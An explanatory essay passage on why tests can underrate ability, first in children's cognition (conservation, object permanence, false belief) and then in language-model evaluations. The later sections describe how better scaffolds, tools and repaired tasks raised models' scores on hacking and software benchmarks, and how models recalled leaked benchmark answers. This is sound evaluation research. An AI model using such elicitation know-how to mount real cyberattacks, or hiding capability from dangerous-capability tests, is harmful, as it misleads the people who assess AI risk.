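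Rochel Gelman dropped the question about equality altogether. She taught children as young as two and a half that one of two covered plates of toys was the "winner", then secretly changed it. If she had only moved the toys or swapped one for another of a different color, the children said it was still the winner. If a toy was missing, they said so, and one child explained, "Jesus took it." They knew that removing an object changes the number and that moving objects does not. But Gelman and Baillargeon caution that the sets were small enough for the children to know exactly how many toys each plate had, and that the test does not show whether they understand that two rows stay equal.

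Children can also pass the standard test by counting. A child who sees two rows of four can count both at the end and get the right answer without thinking about what happened in between. Robert Siegler showed adults only the final displays from several conservation problems and asked whether the quantities were equal. They were always right about number, and often counted. With liquid and clay, which can't be counted, they were right only about 60% of the time. So a correct answer about liquid is better evidence that a child has reasoned about the pouring.

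Gelman and Baillargeon reviewed this work and concluded that preschoolers know more than their failures on Piaget's tests suggest. But preschoolers often need specially designed practice before they show this knowledge, and even then many cannot apply it to other tasks. Older children need no such help, which is a real difference in ability even if younger children partly understand the idea.

### Object permanence

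Piaget thought that young babies do not know an object still exists once they cannot see it. He would let a baby reach for a toy and then cover the toy with a cloth. Before about eight months, babies usually stopped reaching, as if the toy had gone. Slightly older babies lifted the cloth, but if Piaget hid the toy several times in one location and then, while they watched, in another, they searched the first location.

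To pass the search test, a baby must remember the toy, work out that moving the cloth will uncover it, and then coordinate pulling the cloth with grasping the toy. Babies who have just found a toy in one place must also stop themselves from repeating the movement that worked. A baby who knows the toy is there could therefore still fail the test.

In 1985 Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman tested five-month-olds without asking them to do anything except look. They first showed each baby a screen that swung back and forth through a half circle, like a drawbridge, until the baby got bored. Then they put a box behind the screen, which hid the box as it rose. In one event the screen stopped when it reached the box. In the other it swung all the way down, through the space where the box should have been. The babies looked longer at the impossible event, although its full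 swing was the movement that had already bored them. They showed no such preference when the box stood beside the screen, out of its way. The researchers concluded that five-month-olds know that a hidden box still exists and that a screen cannot pass through it.

The looking test removes the need to reach, but a long look does not show what a baby is thinking. In 1999 Susan Rivera, Ann Wakeley and Jonas Langer showed babies the two swings without first boring them with the full one. The babies looked longer at the full swing whether or not there was a box in the way, perhaps because they like to watch more movement. The control with the box beside the screen counts against that explanation, but the two sets of results are still hard to reconcile. Measures of infant looking and choosing are delicate in any case. *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* reported in 2007 that babies prefer a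 helpful puppet, but 37 laboratories working together failed to confirm it, as *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* recounts.

Better evidence comes from experiments that still required babies to reach but changed another part of the test. Bruce Hood and Peter Willatts showed five-month-olds an object and then turned out the lights, so the babies could reach for it without first removing a cloth. They reached more often toward the place where the object had been than toward a place that had been empty. Adele Diamond varied how long babies had to wait before searching for a toy that she had hidden in a new place. At seven and a half months, babies searched the old place after a wait of under two seconds. By 12 months, it took a wait of more than ten seconds for them to make this mistake. The same baby could pass after a short wait and fail after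 a longer one, which is strong evidence that memory limits performance on Piaget's test.

Clumsy reaching does not fully explain why babies fail to search for hidden objects. Yuko Munakata and colleagues trained seven-month-olds to get a distant toy by pulling a towel or pressing a button, then put a transparent or an opaque screen in front of the toy. The required movement was the same, yet babies made it more often when they could see the toy. Munakata proposed that a baby's memory of a hidden object can be too weak to guide an action but strong enough to influence where the baby looks. If so, the looking test and the search test require different strengths of the same knowledge, and the question "does a five-month-old have object permanence?" may have no yes-or-no answer.

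### False belief

To understand others, a child has to realize that people can believe things that are not true. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published a test of this in 1983. In a well-known later version, a doll called Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves. Another doll, Anne, moves the marble to a box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks where she will look for it. Most five-year-olds choose the basket. Most three-year-olds choose the box, where the marble is.

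Young three-year-olds answer correctly much less than half the time, so they are not just guessing between the two locations. They may not understand that Sally has a false belief. But they could also fail because the story requires them to remember both locations and who saw what, to interpret "where will she look" as a question about Sally and not about the marble, and to keep themselves from naming the marble's real location. A child might understand Sally's mistake and still blurt out "the box".

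Henry Wellman, David Cross and Julanne Watson combined the results of 178 studies in a 2001 meta-analysis. On average, children of two and a half were wrong more than 80% of the time. Children reached 50% correct at about three years and eight months, and about 75% a year later. They did better if someone moved the object in order to trick the doll, if they moved it themselves, if the experimenter drew attention to what the doll thought, or if the object was gone by the time they were asked the question. But children still improved with age in the easier versions, and in every country with enough data. Wellman and colleagues concluded that preschoolers gain a new understanding of the mind and don't just get better at taking tests.

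Brian Scholl and Alan Leslie objected that this does not follow. A three-year-old might already understand false beliefs but have trouble suppressing what she knows. As her self-control improved over the next two years, her scores would rise on both easy and hard versions of the test. An age trend alone therefore doesn't show whether children have gained a new concept or become better at using an old one. This objection seems right, but it shows only that early understanding remains possible. To show that it was likely, researchers had to find a version that very young children pass.

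Peipei Setoh, Rose Scott and Renée Baillargeon reported in 2016 that toddlers could score above chance on a false-belief task when its demands were reduced. Earlier changes that made it easier for young children to hold back the object's real location had often raised their scores only from below chance to chance. A score at chance is ambiguous, because the children may have stopped favoring the wrong answer without knowing the right one. Setoh and colleagues thought that toddlers were overwhelmed by the task's combined demands, including the effort of answering a "where" question.

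The researchers therefore reduced two demands at once. In their story, a girl named Emma leaves an apple in one of two containers, and while she is away her brother takes it somewhere else. The toddlers don't know where the apple is, so they don't have to suppress its actual location when they answer. Before the test question, the experimenter also asked two easy practice questions, such as where the apple was when the toddler could see pictures of an apple and a banana. After this practice, children of two and a half pointed to the correct container more often than chance. They failed if the practice was less useful or if the apple ended up in the other container, as Sally's marble does.

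A toddler could get the right answer by pointing to the last place where Emma had the apple, without considering what Emma believes. That rule would also have worked in the version where the apple stayed in the other container, yet toddlers failed that version. Perhaps they followed the rule there too until their own knowledge of the apple's location interfered. The experiment shows that toddlers can pass when two demands are removed at once, although removing one had often not been enough. It is weaker evidence that they understand false belief the way five-year-olds do.

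### A formula for ability and task

In 1969 the psychologists John Flavell and Joachim Wohlwill proposed a formula that makes these disputes easier to state:

P(success) = Pa × Pb^(1−k)

Pa is the probability that the ability is functional in the child. Pb, also between 0 and 1, describes how well the task lets a functional ability show, so a task with many auxiliary demands has a low Pb. The term k starts at 0 when the ability is new and grows toward 1 as the ability consolidates. As k grows, the exponent on Pb falls from 1, where Pb has its full effect, toward 0. Any positive number to the power of 0 is 1, so when k reaches 1 the task no longer makes a difference.

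While the ability is new, a child who certainly has it (Pa = 1) succeeds 50% of the time on a task with Pb = 0.5. When k has reached 0.8, the exponent is 0.2, and 0.5 to the power of 0.2 is about 0.87, so she succeeds about 87% of the time on the same task. The table also gives her success rates on an easier and a harder task.

| Consolidation (k) | Easy task (Pb = 0.9) | Medium task (Pb = 0.5) | Hard task (Pb = 0.2) |
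|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 50% | 20% |
| 0.4 | 94% | 66% | 38% |
| 0.8 | 98% | 87% | 72% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When the ability is new, the child's score can differ by 70 percentage points depending on the task. At k = 0.8, the difference is about 26 points. Samuel and Bryant's results follow this pattern. Dropping the extra question raised five-year-olds' scores by ten points and eight-year-olds' by three. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, found a similar pattern in language models.

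The formula also shows that a single score can have more than one explanation. A child who succeeds half the time may have the ability but be taking a poor test (Pa = 1, Pb = 0.5, k = 0), or she may be taking a perfect test and belong to a group in which half the children lack the ability (Pa = 0.5, Pb = 1). Similarly, the rise with age in Wellman's data is consistent with a growing Pa, as Wellman and colleagues believe, or with a Pa that was high from the start and a growing k, which is close to what Scholl and Leslie suggest.

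A second test narrows the possible values of Pa, the share of children who had the ability. McGarrigle and Donaldson's children conserved 16% of the time with the experimenter and 63% with the bear. If no child without the ability passed (k = 0), Pa must be at least 0.63, because Pb, the chance that a child with the ability passes, cannot be larger than 1. The bear version sets no maximum. The results fit equally well if 63% of the children understood conservation, with a Pb of 1 on the bear task and about 0.26 on the standard task, or if all of them did, with Pb values of 0.63 and 0.16.

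Even the minimum depends on every success being genuine. The formula accounts for tasks that hide an ability, but not for tasks that let children succeed without it. A child might guess correctly, count the final rows, or say "the same" because she was watching the bear. Anyone who uses the formula has to rule out such false successes separately, as Moore and Frye tried to do by letting the bear change the number.

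Testing adults can expose a bad task, as it did with the upturned trap tube. But a task that all the adults pass may still be a bad one for children. Adults have such a firm grasp of number, or of other people's mistakes, that k is close to 1. According to the formula, they would therefore pass nearly any version of the task, including one that most three-year-olds who have only just acquired the idea would fail.

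## Do language models fail tests of abilities they have?

According to Flavell and Wohlwill's formula, a demanding test lowers a beginner's score more than an expert's. In 2024 Hu and Frank checked whether the same is true of language models. If a small model lacks an ability, it should do badly on every test of it. But if it has the ability and struggles with the test's other demands, a less demanding test should raise its score more than a larger model's.

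### Asking a model and measuring its probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to every word that could come next in a text. Researchers can combine these probabilities to calculate the probability of a whole sentence. Hu and Frank used sentence probabilities to test whether models can tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, with pairs such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs".

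In the more demanding format, they showed the model both sentences and asked it to reply with the number of the more grammatical one. A model can fail this by misreading the question or mixing up the numbers. In the less demanding format, they measured the probability the model gave each sentence, without asking it anything, and marked the model correct if the grammatical one was more probable. The sentences differ only in the last word, so the result depends on whether the model gives "chair" or "chairs" the higher probability after "Rachelle had bought that".

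They used a similar contrast to test how well models predict the last word of a passage. For two kinds of reasoning, they compared asking models to produce an answer with asking them to choose one. In one trick question, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but the tempting answer is $3. In the choice format, a model only had to give the correct answer a higher probability than the tempting one.

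Hu and Frank tested 13 openly available models from five families, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training). They called the difference between a model's results in the two formats the demand gap. Models generally did better in the less demanding format, and the gap tended to be smaller in larger models. The p-values in the table give the probability of seeing a link at least this strong between size and gap if the two were unrelated.

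| Ability | More demanding test | Less demanding test | Did the gap shrink with size? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging grammar | Ask which sentence is better | Compare the sentences' probabilities | Yes (p = 0.046) |
| Predicting a word | Ask what comes next, then measure the word's probability | Measure it after the passage alone | Yes (p = 0.005) |
| Completing digit patterns | Write the answer | Choose among set answers | Yes (p = 0.009) |
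| Answering trick questions | Write the answer | Choose between the correct and tempting answers | Not significantly |

One family, Pythia, showed little change with size on most of the tests, perhaps because its developers had trained it on far less text. Hu and Frank also tested one model on digit patterns and word prediction at ten points during its training. The less demanding format gave better results earlier in training, and the gap again shrank as training continued.

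The fact that models choose correct answers more often than they write them is weaker evidence of hidden ability than it looks. A model that knows nothing will sometimes choose the correct answer by luck but will almost never write it by luck, so small models could show a large gap without any hidden ability. On the trick questions, the small models slightly preferred the correct answer to the tempting one, but they preferred various odd answers to both, so it's hard to say they knew the correct answer.

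The grammar test avoids this problem because a guessing model would score 50% in either format. Some models scored close to 50% when asked and did better when Hu and Frank measured probabilities. This is probably their best evidence of a hidden ability, although the link with model size was statistically the weakest of the three.

Millière's *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) recounts a dispute over two ways of testing grammar. Vittoria Dentella and colleagues asked versions of GPT-3 whether sentences were grammatical. The models were often wrong, changed their answers, and said yes too readily. Jennifer Hu and colleagues then compared the probabilities that models assigned to the same sentences, and by this measure the models got nearly everything right. The exception was sentences with one clause nested in the middle of another, on which people also did little better than chance.

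Dentella's group objected that the comparison with people is unfair because nobody can read probabilities out of a person's head. They also argued that people judge a sentence to be right or wrong, not more or less probable than another. This is a good reason not to say that models judge grammar as people do, but it does not explain how models could so consistently give the grammatical sentence a higher probability without being sensitive to grammar. Asking a model for its judgment can also work. When Ben Ambridge and Liam Blything had GPT-3 rate one type of sentence on a five-point scale, its ratings closely matched those of adults.

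An ability that appears only in the probabilities a model assigns to text is less worrying than one a user can draw on. A model that assigns a slightly higher probability to the right recipe for a poison than to a wrong one, but writes neither, would not help someone make the poison. But the results from the model in training suggest that measuring these probabilities might give early warning of an ability that a more demanding test would miss.

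### Limits on computing and competing mechanisms

Millière and Rathkopf describe three causes of misleading failure. One is auxiliary task demands, and another is a limit on how much computing the model can do before it answers. They illustrate this limit with an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing as many times as the tester allows. The model had to fill in the blank in a sentence about someone who puts glow sticks in jars but has to get larger jars because the "____ were too big". After a few repetitions it favored "jars", and after more it favored "glow sticks", the correct answer.

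The remaining cause is interference, in which a model has a mechanism that solves the problem but another mechanism disrupts it. Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a small network learning to add hours on a clock, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. The network first memorized the sums in its training data and later developed a general method. It still got new sums wrong until further training removed the memorized answers, which were interfering with the method. Anyone who looked only at the scores during that period would have thought the network had not yet found the general method, but Nanda's team could detect it by examining the network's internal workings.

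Testers can remove an auxiliary demand by changing the question, and raise a computational limit by allowing the model more computation. Interference is harder to fix because both remedies may fail. Millière and Rathkopf therefore want researchers to study models' internal workings as well as their behavior. The clearest cases of interference so far come from small networks doing arithmetic, and it is hard to say how often interference lowers the scores of large commercial models.

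### Training for people and none for models

In a sentence such as "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty", the verb "are" must agree with "keys", although "man" and "cabinets" come between them. In 2022 Yair Lakretz and colleagues reported that people handled difficult nested sentences of this kind better than language models did.

Andrew Lampinen replied in 2023 that the people and the models had not taken the same test. As Millière and Rathkopf recount, the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When Lampinen added a few examples to the models' prompts to make up for this, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences more deeply nested than any the people had been given.

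The examples may have taught the models something they did not know, but the training could have taught the people something too. Lampinen's result removes the original study's evidence that people are better than models at nested grammar, but it does not show how much either group could do before practice.

The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that comparisons between people and machines should be "species-fair", an aim borrowed from research on animals. Lakretz's models and people were not in comparable situations, and neither were the apes and children in earlier studies. The conditions do not have to be identical. A few examples in a prompt are very different from a training session with feedback, but a subject can learn what the task is from either.

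Researchers can also judge models unfairly by comparing them with an idealized human. The philosopher Cameron Buckner coined the word "anthropofabulation" for defining mental abilities in human terms while exaggerating how well humans perform. A model that fails on nested sentences, for instance, may be failing where most people do. Millière reports that the early model GPT-2 chose the grammatical sentence 81.5% of the time on a widely used collection of sentence pairs. Individual people agreed with the expected answers about 88.6% of the time, so GPT-2 was about seven points behind them, not the 18.5 points a researcher would get by assuming that people are always right.

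### Analogies in a shuffled alphabet

In 2023, Taylor Webb and colleagues reported that GPT-3 matched or beat people on problems such as "If abc changes to abd, what should pqrs change to?" and came close to or beat them on other kinds of analogy. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell suspected that the model relied on its familiarity with the ordinary alphabet, so they shuffled the alphabet. If d and m trade places, for example, abc should change to abm, and kld to kln. They found that people solved these problems about as well as the originals, while GPT models did much worse, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy.

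Webb's group answered that the new problems require counting how far apart letters are in an unfamiliar order, and that language models count badly unless they can run code. On this view, the models understood the analogy but miscounted. Millière and Rathkopf find this plausible. They point out that people also have to keep track of steps through the alphabet, but can look back at the printed letters while doing so.

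The reply is reasonable, because a solver can see what an analogy requires and still miscount, but it covers only part of the evidence. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Mitchell reports that she and Lewis also altered problems with digits and with short stories, and that in most cases the models' performance again fell more than people's. Comparing two stories doesn't require counting letters. For GPT models of that period, a fragile grasp of analogy explains the whole pattern better than poor counting alone.

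### Apple's puzzles

A much more public argument began in June 2025, when a team at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). The study tested models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, using four puzzles that could be made harder one step at a time. In the best known, the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as needed. The solver may move only one disk at a time and may never place a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

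The models had to list every move. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, but models' accuracy began to drop sharply at around seven or eight and fell to almost zero with more. As the puzzles approached that level of difficulty, the models wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. They did no better when the prompt included a step-by-step method for solving the puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalize.

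The same month, Lawsen (2025) argued in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the tests were at fault. Lawsen credited the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing. In the River Crossing puzzle, pairs of people cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, but the Apple team counted the models' answers to these versions as failures.

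Lawsen also argued that listing hundreds of moves tests typing more than reasoning. Some models had cut their lists short and written that the pattern continues. Even when a model tries to write out every move, small error rates add up. If it gets each token right with probability p, it gets a list of T tokens right with probability p^T. Lawsen estimates ten tokens a move, so an eight-disk solution takes about 2,550 tokens. A model that is right on 99.99% of tokens would complete it 77% of the time, but at 99.9% it would do so only 8% of the time.

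When Lawsen asked models for a short program that prints the solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, they nearly always got it right, though Lawsen admits running few trials. Such programs are also a standard exercise, and a model may well have memorized one, so writing the program is weak evidence that the model can plan.

In a later version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible River Crossing puzzles and the towers with more than 12 disks. They kept their main conclusion, and their reply to the point about length is strong. By Lawsen's arithmetic, the models had enough tokens for at least 12 disks, but most collapsed before nine. With eight disks, the first wrong move came around move 40, long before the list became unmanageable. Models also failed at River Crossing with only three pairs, which takes 11 moves.

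A constant chance of error at each move does not fully explain the failures either. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake after move 100 with ten disks, but before move 50 with 12. If the chance of a mistake were the same at every move in both versions, the first one should have come at about the same point. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) also reports that a model's accuracy per step changes over a long task.

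Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested both explanations on another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked it for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, so no answer had to be long. It still had trouble at about eight disks. They then used only River Crossing puzzles that have a solution, and the model reliably transported 100 pairs in a boat for four. It had the most difficulty with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work.

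The Apple team was therefore wrong about part of River Crossing and largely right that output limits did not cause the Tower of Hanoi failures. The models may still have been able to work out what to do. According to *LEAD* (2026), which returned to two of the Apple puzzles, recent research often traces such failures to mistakes in carrying out a plan. Isolating the steps made models more reliable, though complete isolation left them unable to recover from an error. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports that a system built from language models completed a Tower of Hanoi puzzle of more than a million moves without a mistake.

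Letting a model run code can also raise its score. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026), a leading model solved 88% of a set of very long circuit problems when it could run code and 1% when it could not.

Shojaee and colleagues wanted to know whether a model can follow a chain of steps unaided. They compared giving it tools to letting students use software in an exam on integration by hand. Getting the moves right is part of the ability they were testing, but it would be an auxiliary demand in a test of what an attacker could do with the model, since the attacker would have a computer.

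### Right rules and wrong grids

Mitchell's group has used another set of puzzles, ConceptARC, to separate finding a rule from applying it. The solver sees a few pairs of colored grids, works out how the first grid in each pair turns into the second, and makes the same change to a new grid. Each puzzle uses a simple idea such as "inside and outside". *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) reports early scores of 91% for people and 25% for GPT-4.

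In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested three later models. They presented the grids either as images or as tables of numbers that stood for colors. OpenAI's o3 solved 77% of the puzzles when given numbers, compared with 73% for people on their first attempt. It solved under 6% when given images and no tools.

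Beger and colleagues also asked the models to state the rule in words, then judged whether it was the rule the puzzle's designers had intended. The table gives results for models that could run Python code.

| Model | Correct grid, from numbers | Correct grid, from images | Intended rule, from images |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 6.9% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 5.8% | 23.5% |

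Working from images, Gemini stated the intended rule about four times as often as it produced the correct grid. In at least 17.7% of the puzzles, it must have stated the intended rule but produced the wrong grid. The models often misjudged the number of rows and columns in an image, which has little to do with understanding "inside and outside". But even o3 missed the intended rule in 60% of the puzzles, so poor vision can be the whole explanation only if it also kept the models from finding the rules.

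When the models were given the grids as numbers, their scores overestimated their ability instead. About 27% of o3's correct grids came with a rule that was wrong or not the intended one, compared with about 7% for people, and Mitchell warns that such scores can overestimate a model. The human figure is uncertain because Beger and colleagues could not classify about a fifth of the rules people gave with correct grids. People also saw pictures, while the models were given numbers, and nobody has tested whether people given numbers would take the same shortcuts.

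Millière and Rathkopf accuse some researchers of "mechanistic chauvinism", the assumption that a model lacks real competence if it solves a problem differently from a person. They imagine a model that adds numbers by an unfamiliar method. They say the model can add if its method works for any numbers, but not if it has only memorized a long list of sums, because it will fail on a sum that isn't on the list.

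Some of the unintended rules were poor by that standard, whether or not a person would have used them. In one puzzle the solver had to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by color number, and removing the first two. This rule fitted the examples but gave the wrong answer on the new grid. Renumbering the colors would also have changed how it broke some ties. Other unintended rules may be perfectly general, and for those the charge of chauvinism would be fair. Beger and colleagues do not call such rules incorrect. They asked whether models use humanlike ideas, a narrower question than whether models can solve the puzzles.

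Testing a rule on more grids shows more directly how general it is. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) introduced 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. The best model tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23%. It may have found the right rule and made mistakes applying it, or found a narrower rule that happened to work on some of the grids. The scores don't show which, and a test with one grid per puzzle would not have revealed the inconsistency.

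## How much do prompts, tools and faulty tasks lower dangerous-capability scores?

A model can do badly on tests of hacking or unsupervised software work because of how the test is set up. Some low scores rose a great deal after researchers gave the same model better tools, removed faulty tasks, or tested a newer model. In the first two cases the original score was probably too low, but a newer model's higher score may only mean that AI had improved. Published comparisons often mix these changes.

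### A hacking test that allowed no reasoning

*CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) describes a set of security tests that Meta released in April 2024. Some test whether a model can exploit a flaw in a program of about 100 lines. Most models did not fully solve these problems. Bhatt and colleagues concluded that models could not yet do such work by themselves, though they noticed that models with better general programming ability also scored higher.

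Two months later, Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, argued that the test was unrealistically hard. The model received the program's source code and had to answer immediately with one input that would make the program misbehave. It could not write out its reasoning, run the program or correct an answer that was nearly right, whereas human security researchers form a guess, try it and revise it. Glazunov and Brand therefore let models reason in writing, gave them a code browser, a debugger and a way to run Python scripts, and allowed up to 16 steps per attempt.

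They also reran the test in Meta's original format on the same models. The table gives the models' scores, from 0 to 1, on problems involving buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error.

| Model | Original format, one try | Original format, 20 tries | With tools, one try | With tools, 20 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
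| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

Extra tries alone raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 0.02 to 0.20, and all the extra successes were only partial solutions. With tools and room to reason, it scored 0.71 on a single try. Meta had reported a score of 0.05 for this model, which reflected the test's format much more than the model's skill.

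GPT-3.5 Turbo gained almost nothing from the tools, probably because using them is itself difficult. The model has to request the code, write a working script, run the program and report the result, and Glazunov and Brand observed that smaller models struggle to get all of this right in one attempt. Apes new to the trap maze had a similar problem with the stick. The prompt also held smaller models back because it left out that they had to find and exploit a flaw. When Glazunov and Brand added a sentence with this information, Gemini 1.5 Flash's best score rose from 0.26 to 0.72.

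Their results on harder memory errors are less clear-cut. The test had been marking some successes as failures, and GPT-4 Turbo's score on one try doubled from 0.16 to 0.32 when they improved the detection of crashes, without giving the model any help. Adding tools raised the score only to 0.36, but allowing 20 tries with tools raised it to 0.76. Then they discovered that many of the test programs contained an accidental and much easier way to make them crash. After they removed it, the score for 20 tries with tools fell to 0.55.

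GPT-4 Turbo's perfect score on buffer overflows did not show that it was dangerous. Each test program is short and certain to contain a flaw, whereas much of the work in real security research is finding the right place to look in a large system. Glazunov and Brand thought models still had to improve substantially before they could make a difference to professionals. Meta's team had judged that the models of the time were unlikely to disrupt attack or defense, so the two groups largely agreed about the practical risk. They disagreed about how skilled the models were, which matters to anyone using such tests to detect changes in that risk.

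### High school hacking exercises

In March 2024, Google DeepMind reported that its model Gemini 1.0 had solved 24 of 81 exercises from InterCode-CTF, or about 30%. The exercises come from a practice site for high school students, and each requires finding a hidden piece of text called a flag. That December, *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) reported that a system from Palisade Research had solved 81 of 85. The team took this as evidence that earlier studies had not drawn out models' full abilities.

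The Palisade team tested OpenAI's models and never retested Gemini 1.0, so the jump from 30% to 95% doesn't isolate the effect of better prompts and tools. Their results for GPT-4o are more useful. With a simple scaffold, it solved 26 of the 85 exercises in one attempt each, about Gemini's rate, and 43 with ten attempts each. With the improved scaffold and only five attempts each, it solved 79. Having a stronger model, o1-preview, make the plan added two more, bringing the total to 81, or 95%. Nearly all of the rise from 26 to 81 therefore came from the scaffold and the extra attempts.

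The improvements were all straightforward. The simple scaffold had cut each result to 500 characters, shown the model only its last five steps and stopped it after ten. Models often found a flag but ran out of steps before they could submit it. Turtayev and colleagues let the model see its whole history, installed common security software, allowed 30 steps and told the model to write down a thought before each action.

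They then undid several of the changes one at a time to find out which mattered. With the feature that keeps its output in a valid format turned off, the model solved eight fewer exercises. Undoing any of the other changes to the scaffold lowered the total by two to four, so no single fix explains the rise. Formatting, an auxiliary demand here, lowered the score more than a lack of planning did.

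Memorization may account for part of the result. The agents occasionally submitted a flag from a different exercise, which suggests that the models had seen some answers in training. When Turtayev and colleagues told an agent to submit flags without solving anything, it got nine right. Seven of those took only one or two turns, and the team thought these exercises were just easy. Nine answers could not explain a rise of 53, but the check might miss exercises where a model remembered part of a solution and worked out the rest.

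Some of the exercises were also faulty. The Palisade team left out 15 of the original 100, 12 of them because they needed internet resources that were unavailable. An earlier study had included all 100 and reported that GPT-4 solved 40.

### Correct answers that failed

Faulty tasks had a larger effect on SWE-bench, a test that OpenAI used to help judge whether its models had reached its "medium" level of risk for acting autonomously. Each task gives a model a real problem report from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model changes the code, and the problem counts as solved if the new code passes hidden checks.

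OpenAI suspected that some SWE-bench tasks were impossible, so it had 93 software developers examine 1,699 of them (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). In 38.3% of the tasks, at least one of three reviewers found the description too vague. In 61.1%, at least one thought the hidden checks might reject a correct answer. One task required a warning message in the exact words that the project's programmers had agreed on in a discussion the model could not see. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks and chose 500 of the rest. With the best of several scaffolds, GPT-4o solved 33.2% of these, compared with 16% of the full test.

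Removing tasks can raise a score just because the remaining ones are easier. OpenAI checked for this by grouping tasks according to how long they would take a developer, and found that scores also rose within the groups, most clearly for the quicker tasks. So some of the improvement came from removing faulty tasks. But OpenAI dropped a task if even one reviewer had a serious objection, which it acknowledges was probably overzealous. Many of the discarded tasks may have been hard but solvable.

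The scaffold mattered at least as much. On an easier version of the test, GPT-4 solved 2.7% of tasks with an early scaffold that looked up relevant code and 28.3% with a later one.

OpenAI has since abandoned the repaired test as well. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks, which the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 tasks, had serious faults. A model that solved every task except these would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room for further improvement.

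The same audit also found errors that raise scores. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all recite details of some tasks or their solutions, which they must have seen in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the checks required a setting that the description didn't mention, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from a later release of the software. There is no reason to expect leaked answers to raise scores by as much as faulty checks lower them. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but in a later audit it estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are broken too.

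### Getting stuck before the part that matters

Even a sound test can stop a model before it reaches the skill being tested. The AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated computer networks where a model must carry out a whole attack. One of them, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes the attack as having seven steps.

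Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, could not complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so the result does not necessarily mean it is bad at attacking industrial equipment. The model did better at IT attacks on AISI's other network, The Last Ones, a 32-step corporate attack that would take a person about 20 hours. It was the first model to finish that attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

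An attacker who starts in the office network has to get through the IT sections too, so the failure is fair evidence about the model's ability to carry out the whole attack, but almost none about its skill at the industrial part. Testers could measure that skill separately by starting the model beyond the IT sections, much as researchers took the stick out of the trap problem.

AISI later received a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of the same model. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six. AISI treats this as an improvement in the model. The result does not show that the older version would have managed the industrial section if it had got that far. Still, anyone who had concluded from the original failure that Mythos Preview cannot attack industrial systems would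 soon have been wrong about a model with the same name.

AISI's networks are also easier to attack than real ones, because they have no active defenders and models aren't penalized for setting off alarms. A model that completes an attack on one might therefore fail against a well-defended company.

### Putting a number on elicitation

The reruns give very different figures for the effect of elicitation, partly because each test uses its own scale. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. If a technique applied after training raises a model's score, its gain is the amount of computing needed to reach the same score by training a larger model without the technique, divided by the amount used to train the original model.

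For example, researchers taught a small model called Toolformer to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates, although training GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing power. Learning to use tools therefore improved results on those tests more than a roughly twentyfold increase in training computing power would have. Davidson and colleagues could often estimate only a minimum like this one, because they knew only that a particular larger model had done worse.

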